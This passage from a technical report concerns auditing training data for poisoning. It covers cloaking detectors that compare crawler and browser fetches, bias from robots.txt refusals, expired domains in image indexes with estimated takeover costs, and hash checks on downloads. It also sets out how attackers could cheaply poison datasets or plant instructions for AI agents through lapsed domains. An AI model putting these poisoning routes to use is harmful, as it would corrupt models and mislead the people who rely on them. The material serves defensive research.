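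A builder can request Markdown to get cleaner text, but sites may then send different content. When a program identified itself as Chrome but requested Markdown, only 0.3% of sites refused it, but 6.2% sent it different text, a higher share than for any training crawler. Chen and colleagues removed the formatting before comparing the texts, so the change of format alone doesn't explain the difference.

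### What the test misses

PARALLAX compares text, so it cannot detect changed pictures and is no use for checking an image dataset. It can also miss a hidden link into a maze of decoy pages if the link adds no words. A site that detects that the imitation of Chrome is a script might send the same altered page to all 18 requests, and the copies would then match. Builders can reduce this risk by using a full browser for some of the comparisons, though this takes more computing power.

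The sweeps of popular sites took place within about a week, so they would miss a page that a site altered for one afternoon outside that week, even though a crawler might have stored the altered version. Testing three pages per site also reveals little about an archive of thousands of articles.

The most serious gap in an outside audit is cloaking that targets only a vendor's own IP addresses, because nobody else can connect from them. An auditor who requests a page once as a browser and once with GPTBot's user-agent string may get the public page both times and wrongly conclude that the site serves GPTBot the same page it serves people.

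Chen and colleagues partly got around this by using Anthropic's product to make its live fetcher retrieve 326 pages from Anthropic's own network. Of the 180 pages where sites had refused an imitation of that fetcher, sites blocked the real one on only 2%, although the fetcher itself declined to fetch another 14%. An outsider can't direct a training crawler to a chosen page this way, so only OpenAI can find out what GPTBot receives, and only Common Crawl can find out what CCBot receives. The effort required is a poor reason for a vendor not to run the test, since Chen and colleagues estimate that it could repeat their whole protocol from its own addresses in an afternoon.

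Someone who downloads a Common Crawl archive can't repeat the original requests. Comparing the stored text with today's page will reveal differences, but ordinary edits made in the months since the crawl may have caused them. A better option is to ask Common Crawl to fetch a sample of pages as a browser would during each crawl and publish the results.

### Earlier detectors

Two decades before PARALLAX, researchers were using repeated visits to measure how much pages ordinarily change. In *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005), Wu and Davison fetched 250,000 pages both as Googlebot and as a browser. They treated a page as suspicious if its browser copy and a crawler copy differed by more words than two crawler copies did. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that about 3% of the pages were cloaked. They then compared four copies of each of 47,170 pages that Google returned for popular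 searches and found cloaking on about 9%.

Much of this cloaking was harmless. For example, some sites left out advertisements or session-tracking codes when they recognised a crawler. Wu and Davison examined 100 of the cloaked pages and judged that 33 were manipulating search rankings and 35 were acceptable. They could not decide about the other 32.

Wu and Davison's 2006 detector was designed to identify manipulative pages automatically. It compared a crawler copy of each page with a browser copy to find candidates, then fetched one more copy of each kind and passed all four to a trained classifier. In tests on pages they had labelled by hand, 93% of the pages it flagged were manipulative, and it found 85% of the manipulative pages. On a different set of pages, the share of flagged pages that were manipulative fell from 91.5% to 77% when the classifier used only two copies. All the requests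 came from a university network, so the detector missed any site that recognised Googlebot by its IP address.

By 2016, sellers of cloaking software were collecting those addresses systematically. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking packages advertised on underground forums. Three used the same subscription list, which cost $350 a year and contained 54,166 addresses linked to search engines and other crawlers. Its seller updated it twice a day. Another package came with a list of more than 50 million addresses belonging to security companies, universities, cloud providers and others.

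Most of Invernizzi's team worked at Google and could send requests from Google's own crawling network. They fetched each page three times with each of 11 combinations of browser and network, including home and mobile connections. Their classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of honest pages and missed 18% of cloaked ones. Some of the false alarms arose because the visits to a page could be far apart in time. PARALLAX avoids this problem by finishing its visits within two minutes. Invernizzi and colleagues also compared screenshots, which PARALLAX does not do. Removing the screenshot comparison from their classifier caused more missed cloaking than removing any other type of comparison.

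These older classifiers would be poor at detecting poisoned training data because they were trained on web spam. Spammers stuffed the crawler's copy with popular search terms or redirected people to shops selling counterfeits. Someone planting text for a model doesn't need to do either. PARALLAX doesn't rely on what a cloaked page usually looks like, but the auditor still has to decide whether a difference matters.

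### Choosing pages and networks

A builder testing one crawler needs four requests per page instead of 18, with three sent as a browser and one as the crawler. Testing every page would still quadruple the size of the crawl, so most builders will have to test a sample.

The size of the sample depends on its purpose. A few thousand sites are enough to estimate how common altered text is, as the October survey did. Finding a particular altered page is much harder. If a site alters a tenth of its pages, three randomly chosen pages will include an altered one only 27% of the time, while thirty will do so 96% of the time. A sensible sample therefore includes many pages from the sites that contribute most to the corpus and a few from a random selection of the rest. Testing only homepages would leave out most of the corpus.

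A large test can also produce many false alarms. If it flags 400 of 10,000 sites, as many as 100 could be due to chance. Fetching the flagged pages again a few days later should remove most false alarms, judging by how few recurred for Chen and colleagues. But someone may have briefly altered a page on purpose, so the builder should mark pages that return to normal as unresolved instead of clearing them.

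The crawler's requests should come from the network that the real crawl uses. The browser's requests should come from both that network and an unrelated one, preferably a home connection in the same country. The browser request from the crawler's network shows whether the site reacts to the crawler's name, and the one from the unrelated network shows whether it reacts to the crawler's address. Without the outside request, the builder would miss a site that sends its altered page to every visitor from the crawler's network, including one that identifies itself as Chrome.

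Adding more networks brings diminishing returns. Invernizzi and colleagues still got acceptable results without the mobile connection, but cutting the system down much further doubled the share of cloaked pages it missed.

### Acting on a mismatch

Before treating a mismatch as suspicious, a builder should open the page in a full browser and let its scripts run. This will reveal pages that the site merely pre-rendered for the crawler. If the crawler's copy is shorter, the builder should check what it omits.

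Text that appears only in the crawler's copy deserves more caution, because no human visitor could have objected to it. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI answer services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that only the crawler received. A corpus builder can do the same and hold back the affected documents until someone has read the extra text. If that text is false or promotional, the builder should test more of the site's pages before keeping any of them.

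Removing every site with a mismatch would be too strict, because much of the cloaking that Wu and Davison examined was harmless. Replacing the crawler's copy with the browser's copy can mean using a false identity to collect text that the site deliberately withheld from crawlers. The browser's copy is easier to justify as evidence for an audit than as training data. In every case, the builder should store the test result with the document.

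### How refusals bias a corpus

Refusals change the mix of sites in a corpus, even though they add no false text. Among the popular sites that Chen and colleagues tested, 28% of news sites refused training crawlers, compared with 15% of software sites. More than 30% of government and health sites refused them, although the health figure is based on only 66 sites.

The difference between reliable and unreliable news sites is larger still. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. For CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, the figures in May 2025 were 48% and 3%. Common Crawl obeys these files, so a builder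 who relies on it loses access to new pages from about half of the reputable sites but almost none of the misinformation sites.

A crawler that ignored robots.txt would find a smaller gap between reputable and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot and found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. They also made an ordinary request before and after, and excluded sites that stopped answering it. Under Anthropic-AI, another of Anthropic's crawler names, the gap partly returned, with 18.0% of reputable sites refusing and 10.2% of misinformation sites. Most of the bias thus comes from obeying robots.txt, so a builder who obeys it collects a more biased sample than one who ignores it.

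The effect on a trained model may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. This reduced the text by 8%, slightly lowered the share of news and science, and raised that of personal blogs. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge was 42.5 with the full corpus, 42.8 with the reduced one, and 42.6 when they also removed 1,158 news publishers.

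Fan and colleagues think other sites filled the gap by republishing articles or reporting the same facts. Passages from the *New York Times* remained in the reduced corpus because other sites had copied them. The copies preserve the knowledge but weaken the link to its source, since the text now depends on whoever runs the copying site.

Some losses did show up. Restoring the medical sites late in training raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0. Models trained on the reduced corpus were also worse at rejecting statements deliberately altered to mislead, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the missing news articles. This weakness matters more for poisoning than the unchanged average does, but it was found in small models and may not hold for large ones.

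A crawler's log is a better guide to which sites are missing than robots.txt files are, provided that the builder sorts the refusals by subject and type of site before filtering begins. Of the refusals of live AI fetchers that Chen and colleagues recorded, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not bar them. If the log shows that half of the medical publishers are missing, the builder can ask them for a licence or look for another trustworthy source.

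## Counting how much of a dataset sits on expired domains

The maintainer of an index dataset can measure part of the risk that arises between collection and download, which may be months or years apart, by counting how many of the listed images are on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues made this count for ten datasets in 2022 and later added three more. Requesting a page as a crawler and then as a browser only shows how a site treats different visitors on one day.

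### From a list of addresses to a list of lapsed names

The maintainer first reduces each address to its registered domain, the part that somebody pays for. In a made-up address at photos.example.co.uk, that is example.co.uk. A maintainer who looked up the full name might mistake a subdomain that the owner had switched off for a lapsed registration. Checking domains also saves a great deal of work for a dataset like LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images on only about 5.6 million domains.

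The maintainer then looks up each domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the code NXDOMAIN if it has no record of the name. A single NXDOMAIN response is weak evidence that a domain has expired, since a name can disappear for a day through someone's mistake. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain from two distant data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and called a domain expired only if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN. They sent at most 500 lookups a second. At that rate, one pass over LAION-400M's domains takes just over three hours, which is too little time to justify skipping the check.

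The result should count images, because one lapsed photo host can matter more than a thousand lapsed blogs. If $X$ is the set of expired domains, $n_d$ the number of images listed on domain $d$, and $N$ the number of images in the whole index, the exposed share is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d \in X} n_d.$$

Not every name in $X$ is open to registration. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to most expired names under general endings such as .com. The owner usually has 30 to 45 days to renew without a penalty, then another 30 days to recover the name, and the registry releases it 5 days later. Country endings such as .uk have their own rules. A name can also be missing from the DNS because its owner, who still pays for it, has not connected it to a name server.

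Carlini and colleagues therefore separately counted "buyable" domains, meaning expired domains that at least one registrar (a company that sells domain registrations) was offering in August 2022. They excluded domains that a squatter had already bought for resale, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

### Why the count is too low

The lookups find only names that no longer work. Once someone re-registers an expired name and connects it to a server, it works again, and the maintainer counts it as healthy even though a stranger now controls the images. Infoblox, a company that handles DNS lookups for businesses, estimates that buyers re-register about 65,000 expired domains a day, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026). Muzammil and colleagues, who used Infoblox's data, found 1.5 million re-registrations in 32 days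 of summer 2025, or about 47,000 a day.

Requiring four failed lookups also excludes domains that lapsed recently. A domain that stopped working in June 2022 still resolved in the May lookup, so it isn't counted. Registrars for generic top-level domains must also show a notice at a newly expired name, so the name can keep resolving for weeks after its owner stops paying.

The count of buyable domains is lower still, because Carlini and colleagues checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. An attacker could also reach images that neither count includes by paying a squatter or breaking into a working site.

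However, names that an owner pays for but has not connected to a server inflate the count of expired domains. Checking with registrars removes these names, so the buyable share is the safer lower bound.

A maintainer can find many of the re-registered names with one more query. WHOIS, the public record of domain registrations, normally gives the date when the current registration began. If that date is later than $t_i$, when the maintainer collected the image, the registration has changed since. Muzammil and colleagues detect re-registrations similarly, by comparing a new record's creation date with older records. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on websites that load files from other people's domains, proposes blocking requests to any domain registered after a chosen date. A client could apply the same policy to an index, using the collection date as the cut-off.

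This would throw away some harmless images, since an owner who forgot to renew may have bought the name back. WHOIS records rarely show whether that happened because most now hide the owner's identity. Muzammil and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, given how long owners have to recover a name. Losing a few harmless images matters little in a dataset of hundreds of millions.

### The results, in shares and in images

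The table gives the shares from the version that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. We calculated the numbers of images by multiplying each share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Size (millions) | On expired domains | Approximate number | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 3,900 | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 4,500 | at least 0.61% |
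| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 96,000 | at least 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 34,000 | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 143,000 | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 2.9 million | at least 0.05% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 6.7 million | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 12.5 million | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 4.7 million | at least 0.02% |
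| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 11.3 million | at least 0.10% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 525,000 | at least 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 660,000 | at least 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 320,000 | at least 0.01% |

The lookups in May and August 2022 cannot have covered the three datasets from 2023, and the paper gives no other lookup date for those datasets. Their low shares of data on expired domains are therefore only loosely comparable with the rest.

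The 0.71% of LAION-400M on expired domains is about 2.9 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 204,000 of them. Controlling 0.01% of the dataset, or 40,800 images, would have cost less than $60 a year, or about 0.15 cents per image. Carlini and colleagues needed to replace only 1,000 images per target in their own experiment, so the cost would hardly have deterred an attacker.

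Carlini and colleagues state that 0.01% of every dataset would cost at most $60 at July 2023 prices, though the caption of their cost graph qualifies this with "often". The qualification seems warranted for LAION-2B-en, MMC4-FF and OBELISC, where even $1,000 buys a share that rounds to 0.01%. The number of images in a 0.01% share also varies widely, with six in PubFig and more than 232,000 in LAION-2B-en.

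Anyone who quotes these figures should check which version they come from. The first version, from 2023, gives the share an attacker could buy for $10,000, while the later one uses a budget of $1,000. The text of the later version still gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which corresponds to the $10,000 budget.

Comparing the two versions also shows how unevenly the images are spread across domains. Spending ten times as much raised the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could control only from 0.05% to 0.06%. The prices date from different times and the shares are rounded, but most of the images that an attacker could control cheaply seem to be on a small number of domains with many images each. A maintainer with little time can therefore remove much of the risk by checking the largest domains first.

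### Age, and a dataset exposed on its first day

Exposure grows with age because registrations keep lapsing while the index stays the same. The three oldest datasets, all collections of faces, have the highest shares of data on expired domains. Dividing each share by the years between release and 2022 gives slightly more than half a percentage point a year for all three. The same calculation gives about a quarter of a point for CC3M, so age isn't the only influence. Sites that host pictures of celebrities may disappear faster than others. These rates exclude expired domains that new owners had already registered.

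COYO-700M doesn't fit the trend. It was released in 2022, yet its share is twice that of LAION-400M and higher than that of CC3M, which was four years old by then. While writing their paper, Carlini and colleagues checked the COYO-700M index on the day it was released, 30 August. They found that 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000, were already on expired domains that could have been bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collection had taken nearly a year, so some of the first domains had lapsed before the last images were added.

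Slow collection explains why the share was above zero on the first day, but not why it was higher than in datasets that had been public for years. Part of the reason may be a looser test, since lookups in May could not have covered a list published at the end of August. The sites may also have been less stable.

A dataset's release date is a poor guide to the age of its index, so a maintainer should store the collection date with every entry. The maintainer should also repeat the domain lookups just before publication and remove the domains that fail. This brings exposure close to zero at release, but it starts to grow again the next day as more domains expire.

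### Who still downloads these lists

A lapsed domain can harm only clients who download the indexed images after an attacker has taken over the domain. By 2022, several of the datasets had been public for years, and their users might all have been sharing older copies. To check whether people were still downloading from the original URLs, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022, they ran a server that recorded the time, full URL and headers of each request, along with a scrambled form of the sender's IP address.

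The server answered every image request with a 404 error, which download tools skip, so clients lost nothing they would otherwise have received. The front page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the name to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, and most had nothing to do with the datasets. Search engines and other crawlers also visit old domains. Carlini and colleagues counted a network address as having downloaded a dataset only if it met two conditions within one stretch of time:

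- **Recall:** it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

A general crawler is likely to fail at least one of these conditions because it requests many other pages on the same domains or misses most of the listed pictures. The figures for CC3M show how much each condition removed in a month.

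| Condition applied to CC3M | Network addresses | Image requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| Precision only | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| Recall only | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

Recall accounts for nearly all of the filtering. The 64 remaining addresses are less than 3% of the original number but sent more than half of the requests. Carlini and colleagues elsewhere give a lower figure for CC3M, at least 29 downloads a month, and don't explain the difference.

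The order of the requests supports the method. An index lists its images in random order, and most of these clients requested them in exactly that order, which is hard to explain except as a download of the dataset. Some clients finished in a few hours and others took weeks.

The minimum number of monthly downloads ranged from 2 for LAION-1B-nolang to 33 for Conceptual 12M. Carlini and colleagues write that newer datasets attract more downloads, but the trend is weak, since PubFig, from 2010, had at least 15 a month and the newer LAION-400M had at least 10. The server ran for a year, and they report that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months of that time.

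The true number was probably higher, because the recall condition could exclude clients who split the download over several machines or paused and resumed from another network address. It would also exclude anyone who downloaded only part of a dataset, which is how most people use the largest ones. For example, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, and its users are exposed to the same lapsed domains.

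Nobody knows how many of the 800 downloads led to a trained model. Some may have been student projects or failed attempts. But the downloads show that people still use old indexes, so these can't be assumed harmless on the grounds that everyone already has a copy.

### Searching for attacks that had already happened

Buying an expired domain is easy, and the weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had exploited it. They searched for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. They took the date of the last purchase from WHOIS records and compared images using cryptographic hashes and a looser, model-based measure of visual similarity.

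CC3M was the best dataset to search because the researchers still had its original files. Among domains with more than ten images, the looser measure flagged one as suspicious. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing hashes flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners. Their registrations had lapsed temporarily, and the sites had saved their images in a new format, which changed the hashes.

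Expired domains can contaminate a dataset even when nobody intends to poison it. The squatter was not an attacker, but anyone who downloaded CC3M could still have received advertisements paired with captions written for other pictures.

Carlini and colleagues no longer had the original files for LAION-400M, only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model called CLIP had computed from each image. They compared these with their own downloads from April and August 2022 and counted an image as changed if the similarity fell below 0.99. By August, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. Because so many images change harmlessly, a changed image alone is not evidence of an attack.

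The researchers then examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. Some still had their original owners, some were for sale and others had removed the pictures.

This is good evidence that nobody had taken over a large part of either dataset by August 2022, but much weaker evidence against a small attack. A few thousand domains are only about 0.1% of those with changed images, and the search of CC3M skipped every domain with ten images or fewer. An attacker who needs only 1,000 images could spread them over many small sites.

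The method would also miss an attacker who restored the original images before the researchers downloaded them, or who sent poisoned ones only to certain visitors. A small alteration designed to keep the embedding nearly the same would pass the 0.99 test. If an owner sells a domain without letting the registration lapse, the WHOIS creation date may not change. Carlini and colleagues searched only two of the ten datasets in the original audit.

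### The record from 2024 to 2026

No one has publicly repeated the full audit since. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets* describes a partial recount of CC3M from October 2023, which found 112,843 domain names in the index but gives no total for the expired ones. The shares from 2022 are now more than four years old. If the older datasets have kept losing domains at the same rate as the face collections, their expired shares have probably risen by about two percentage points, minus any domains that new owners have since registered.

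LAION reissued its largest index in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the revision removed 2,236 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. So a maintainer can remove entries years after an index is released, and could do the same for entries on lapsed domains. Nobody has published a count of lapsed domains in the new edition.

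Recent downloads show how many addresses still work. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of 371.8 million addresses returned a file in a partly finished download of DataComp, another large index of captioned images. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, the maintainers tested a sample of its addresses in August 2026 and could still download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs.

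Neither figure can replace an audit of domain ownership. The 89 million DataComp addresses that failed include deleted pictures and refused requests as well as expired domains. More importantly, an address that still works may be on a domain that has a new owner. A maintainer who checks only whether files arrive will remove expired domains that nobody has bought yet but keep those whose new owners serve files.

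There is also no publicly confirmed case from these years of anyone poisoning a training set through an expired domain. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, which reproduces an entry from MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the work of Carlini and colleagues as an exercise. Even so, joint guidance that security agencies issued in May 2025 lists expired domains among the risks in the supply of training data, according to DWT's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

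The closest case is in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which found that propaganda sites had got into Common Crawl. Publishers can do that from their own domains, without taking over anyone else's. Antipov's *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (October 2026) reported on 36 addresses on dead domains that search tools for AI agents still returned. Someone who registered those domains could put instructions in front of an agent, though nobody had shown that this was happening on a large scale. That danger concerns live answers rather than training data.

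Outside AI, criminals routinely use expired domains. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes a campaign, reported in 2022, in which attackers re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading its code, which the attackers used to steal customers' card details. An index with old addresses has the same weakness, since programs keep fetching from a domain long after people have forgotten it.

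Most buyers seem to want human visitors. Muzammil and colleagues identified more than 9,000 malicious sites, most commonly gambling sites, among the re-registered domains that Infoblox's customers had looked up. Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes a group that used its purchases for illegal streaming and malware. SC Media reports that the group bought more than 10,000 domains, which works out to an average of up to $700 each.

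Domains in an image index can be far cheaper because people who buy expired domains in bulk see little value in a name with few human visitors. Miramirkhani and colleagues argued in 2022 that some expired names still receive automated traffic that matters for security, yet attract so little commercial interest that an attacker can register them without an auction. The lack of competition keeps poisoning cheap and may also explain why nobody has found an attack, since bulk buyers have so far had better ways to make money from expired domains.

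## Checking downloads against hashes

A client that checks only domain registrations will miss an image that changed while its domain kept the same owner. Comparing hashes detects the change regardless of who owns the domain, but only if someone recorded the hashes before the image changed.

### How the check works

The maintainer publishes the hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ of each image $x_i$, and the client keeps a downloaded file $x_i'$ only if $H(x_i') = h_i$. $H$ is normally SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The client has to hash the file exactly as it arrived, because resizing or converting the image would change the hash. The hashes take up little space compared with the images. SHA-256 hashes for the 5.5 billion images in Re-LAION-5B would fill about 177 gigabytes, whereas a download of the original LAION-5B described in the *img2dataset* documentation took up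 240 terabytes.

In this made-up example, an index lists a photograph of a heron, and a client downloads it under three circumstances. The hashes in the table are shortened.

| What the site returns | Hash in the index | Hash of the download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 7f3a… | 7f3a… | Keep |
| The same photograph, saved again at lower quality | 7f3a… | c81e… | Discard |
| An advertisement from the domain's new owner | 7f3a… | 20b6… | Discard |

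A client that checks hashes discards a re-encoded picture of a heron as well as an advertisement served in its place, and it can't tell from the hashes which is which. Changing a single pixel alters about half the bits of a SHA-256 hash, and so does replacing the whole picture. This sensitivity is tied to the function's security, since nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

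### What the check costs

Carlini and colleagues measured how many files a hash check would reject from CC3M, a dataset released in 2018. They had copies of the files downloaded that year, so they downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023 and compared the hashes.

| CC3M | Images (millions) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the index | 3.3 | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 | 88% |
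| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 | 33% |

A client who checked hashes in 2023 would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Of the lost images, 0.4 million had gone offline and would have been missing even without the check. The check would have rejected 1.8 million (62%) of the 2.9 million images still available. If the losses were steady, about a fifth of the remaining images dropped out each year, so a client who downloads soon after release should lose far fewer.

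Nearly all of the rejected images were probably harmless, since the earlier search of CC3M had found no attacker.

It is less clear how much the loss would hurt a model, since Carlini and colleagues counted lost images but did not measure lost accuracy. Some evidence suggests that it might not hurt much. In *How to deal with images that cannot be downloaded?*, a discussion started by vtddggg (2023), Gabriel Ilharco, one of DataComp's maintainers, wrote that training on half of an unfiltered pool worked nearly as well as training on all of it. But the images that pass a hash check come disproportionately from sites that leave old files alone, so they are not a random half. A builder worried about this bias could train one small model on the data with the hash check and another on the data without it, then compare them.

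Harmless changes are even more likely to make a hash check fail with text. *RefinedGAW*, the collection of German academic pages, identifies each document by part of a SHA-256 hash of the text that its maintainers' software extracted. Hashing only this text avoids mismatches caused by menus and layout, but a new date or footer can still change the hash. In the sample that the maintainers tested in August, only 5% of web pages produced exactly the archived text. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the same difficulty for training text in general, since a slight change of wording gives an entirely different hash even if the meaning stays the same.

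PDF files are more stable, but the text-recognition model used to extract their text does not always give the same output for the same file. In the sample, 23% of the PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the archived file, but only 8% produced the archived text. A maintainer who indexes PDFs should therefore publish a hash of the original file as well as one of the text.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash would let the client keep the re-encoded heron. The hashing software typically shrinks the picture, discards fine detail and records the coarse pattern of light and dark as a string of bits. The client accepts a download if its string differs from the published one in only a few bits. COYO-700M's maintainers publish perceptual hashes computed with a program called pHash.

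Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate harmless changes, but this also lets some harmful ones through. Many different files have nearly the same perceptual hash, and an attacker needs only one that is poisoned. Researchers have altered pictures to defeat such hashes, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. Comparing embeddings from a model such as CLIP has the same weakness.

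Perceptual hashes are still useful against accidents, such as a squatter's advertisement or a picture that reads "image not found". A client could also combine them with WHOIS registration dates. It would keep every exact match, and keep a perceptual match if the domain's current registration began before the maintainer collected the image. This would recover many legitimately changed images and exclude altered images from anyone who had re-registered a lapsed domain since then. It would not stop an attacker who broke into a site whose owner had not changed.

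### Sharing the files themselves

A maintainer can avoid these losses by storing the pictures and giving every client the same copies. Size is one obstacle, but the smallest version of DataComp takes up only 450 gigabytes, and Ilharco still refused when vtddggg asked the maintainers to release it as files. His reason was that the index was meant to respect deletions. If someone takes a picture off the web, it also disappears from the dataset for anyone who downloads later, whereas a shared archive would keep a public copy.

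That benefits people who never agreed to appear in a dataset, though it doesn't affect copies that clients already have. It also weakens security. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the DataComp pool, notes that everyone who wants the dataset has to scrape the web for it, so each new user depends on whatever the sites return that day.

European copyright law is another obstacle. RefinedGAW's maintainers write that the rules for mining a corpus are much clearer than those for keeping and redistributing one, and that European research groups have held back finished corpora for this reason. The maintainers publish only the index, but may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication studies.

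*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids most of the copyright problem by including only public-domain images, which its maintainers archive and host. If they have to remove a picture, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million others. They also point out that downloading from an index makes the original hosts, often public institutions, pay for the traffic. The drawback is that such a collection has millions of images, while LAION-5B has billions.

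Clients should also check hashes on stored copies. They lose nothing by doing so, because the files are not supposed to change. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify a large download from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. A staff member replied that the platform already names such files by their SHA-256 hashes.

| | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Shared copies |
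|---|---|---|---|
| An honest site re-encodes a picture | Client loses it | Client keeps it | No effect |
| A squatter serves advertisements | Client rejects them | Client rejects them | No effect |
| A skilled attacker replaces a picture | Client rejects it | Client may accept it | No effect |
| The owner deletes a picture | Client loses it | Client loses it | It stays until the maintainer removes it |
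| Main cost | Lost data | Little security | Storage, privacy and copyright |

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

Published hashes protect users only if the download software checks the downloaded files against them. Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied, only two small face collections, PubFig and FaceScrub, had cryptographic hashes of their images. Neither came with an official download program, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset, and only one script per dataset could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

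LAION-5B's original hash was easy to misunderstand because it covered only the text of the URL and caption. It could be used to detect an altered caption, but not a change in the image the client received.

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool used for most of the downloads they had observed. But three datasets released after their paper was public, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, did not include hashes.

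The hash-checking option in img2dataset is still off by default. The documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it rejects some images that are still good. By default, the tool records a SHA-256 hash of each original file, so a client who skipped the check can later compare those hashes with a published list, even after resizing the images. This works only if the maintainer's list also uses SHA-256. The documentation's example of a check for datasets such as LAION-5B uses MD5, an older hash function.

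LAION (2024) also describes the image hashes behind Re-LAION-5B, the 2024 reissue, as MD5, although Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256 for the same family of datasets. Making a file that matches the MD5 hash of somebody else's file is still impractical, but a person who makes both files can give them the same hash. A site that supplied the original picture could therefore have prepared a matching substitute in advance, which is a good reason to prefer SHA-256.

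LAION computed these hashes in March 2023 in response to the poisoning study, and later used them to find links to images of child sexual abuse that it had to remove. It compared the hashes with lists from child protection organisations and found the matches without opening any images. heise's *RE-LAION-5B* confirms that each entry in the new edition has a hash of the image file itself. People downloading the images still have to know to check the hash, and LAION's download page for the English part of the dataset has no dataset card, which would normally explain the dataset to users. The page recorded 4,269 downloads of the index in one month.

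DataComp's pool also includes image hashes, but its official download script did not check them in July 2023, judging by the code that a user quoted in the GitHub discussion. The maintainers updated the script the next month, after that user suggested more retries for failed downloads, but nobody in the discussion mentions a hash check. More of the images have disappeared since then. Users reported downloading 86% to 95% of them in 2023, whereas *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest version, or 77%, were still accessible. The study also warns that users who download from the index may be exposed to poisoning.

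One participant in the discussion asked how anyone could know that two users with 92% of the images had the same 92%. Romain Beaumont, who wrote img2dataset, replied that it made more sense to accept that the web changes and adapt training to it, for instance by estimating whether two collections have a similar distribution. Such an estimate may be good enough for comparing experiments, but it offers little protection against poisoning. Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000 altered images per target in a dataset of about 400 million, too few to change the overall distribution noticeably.

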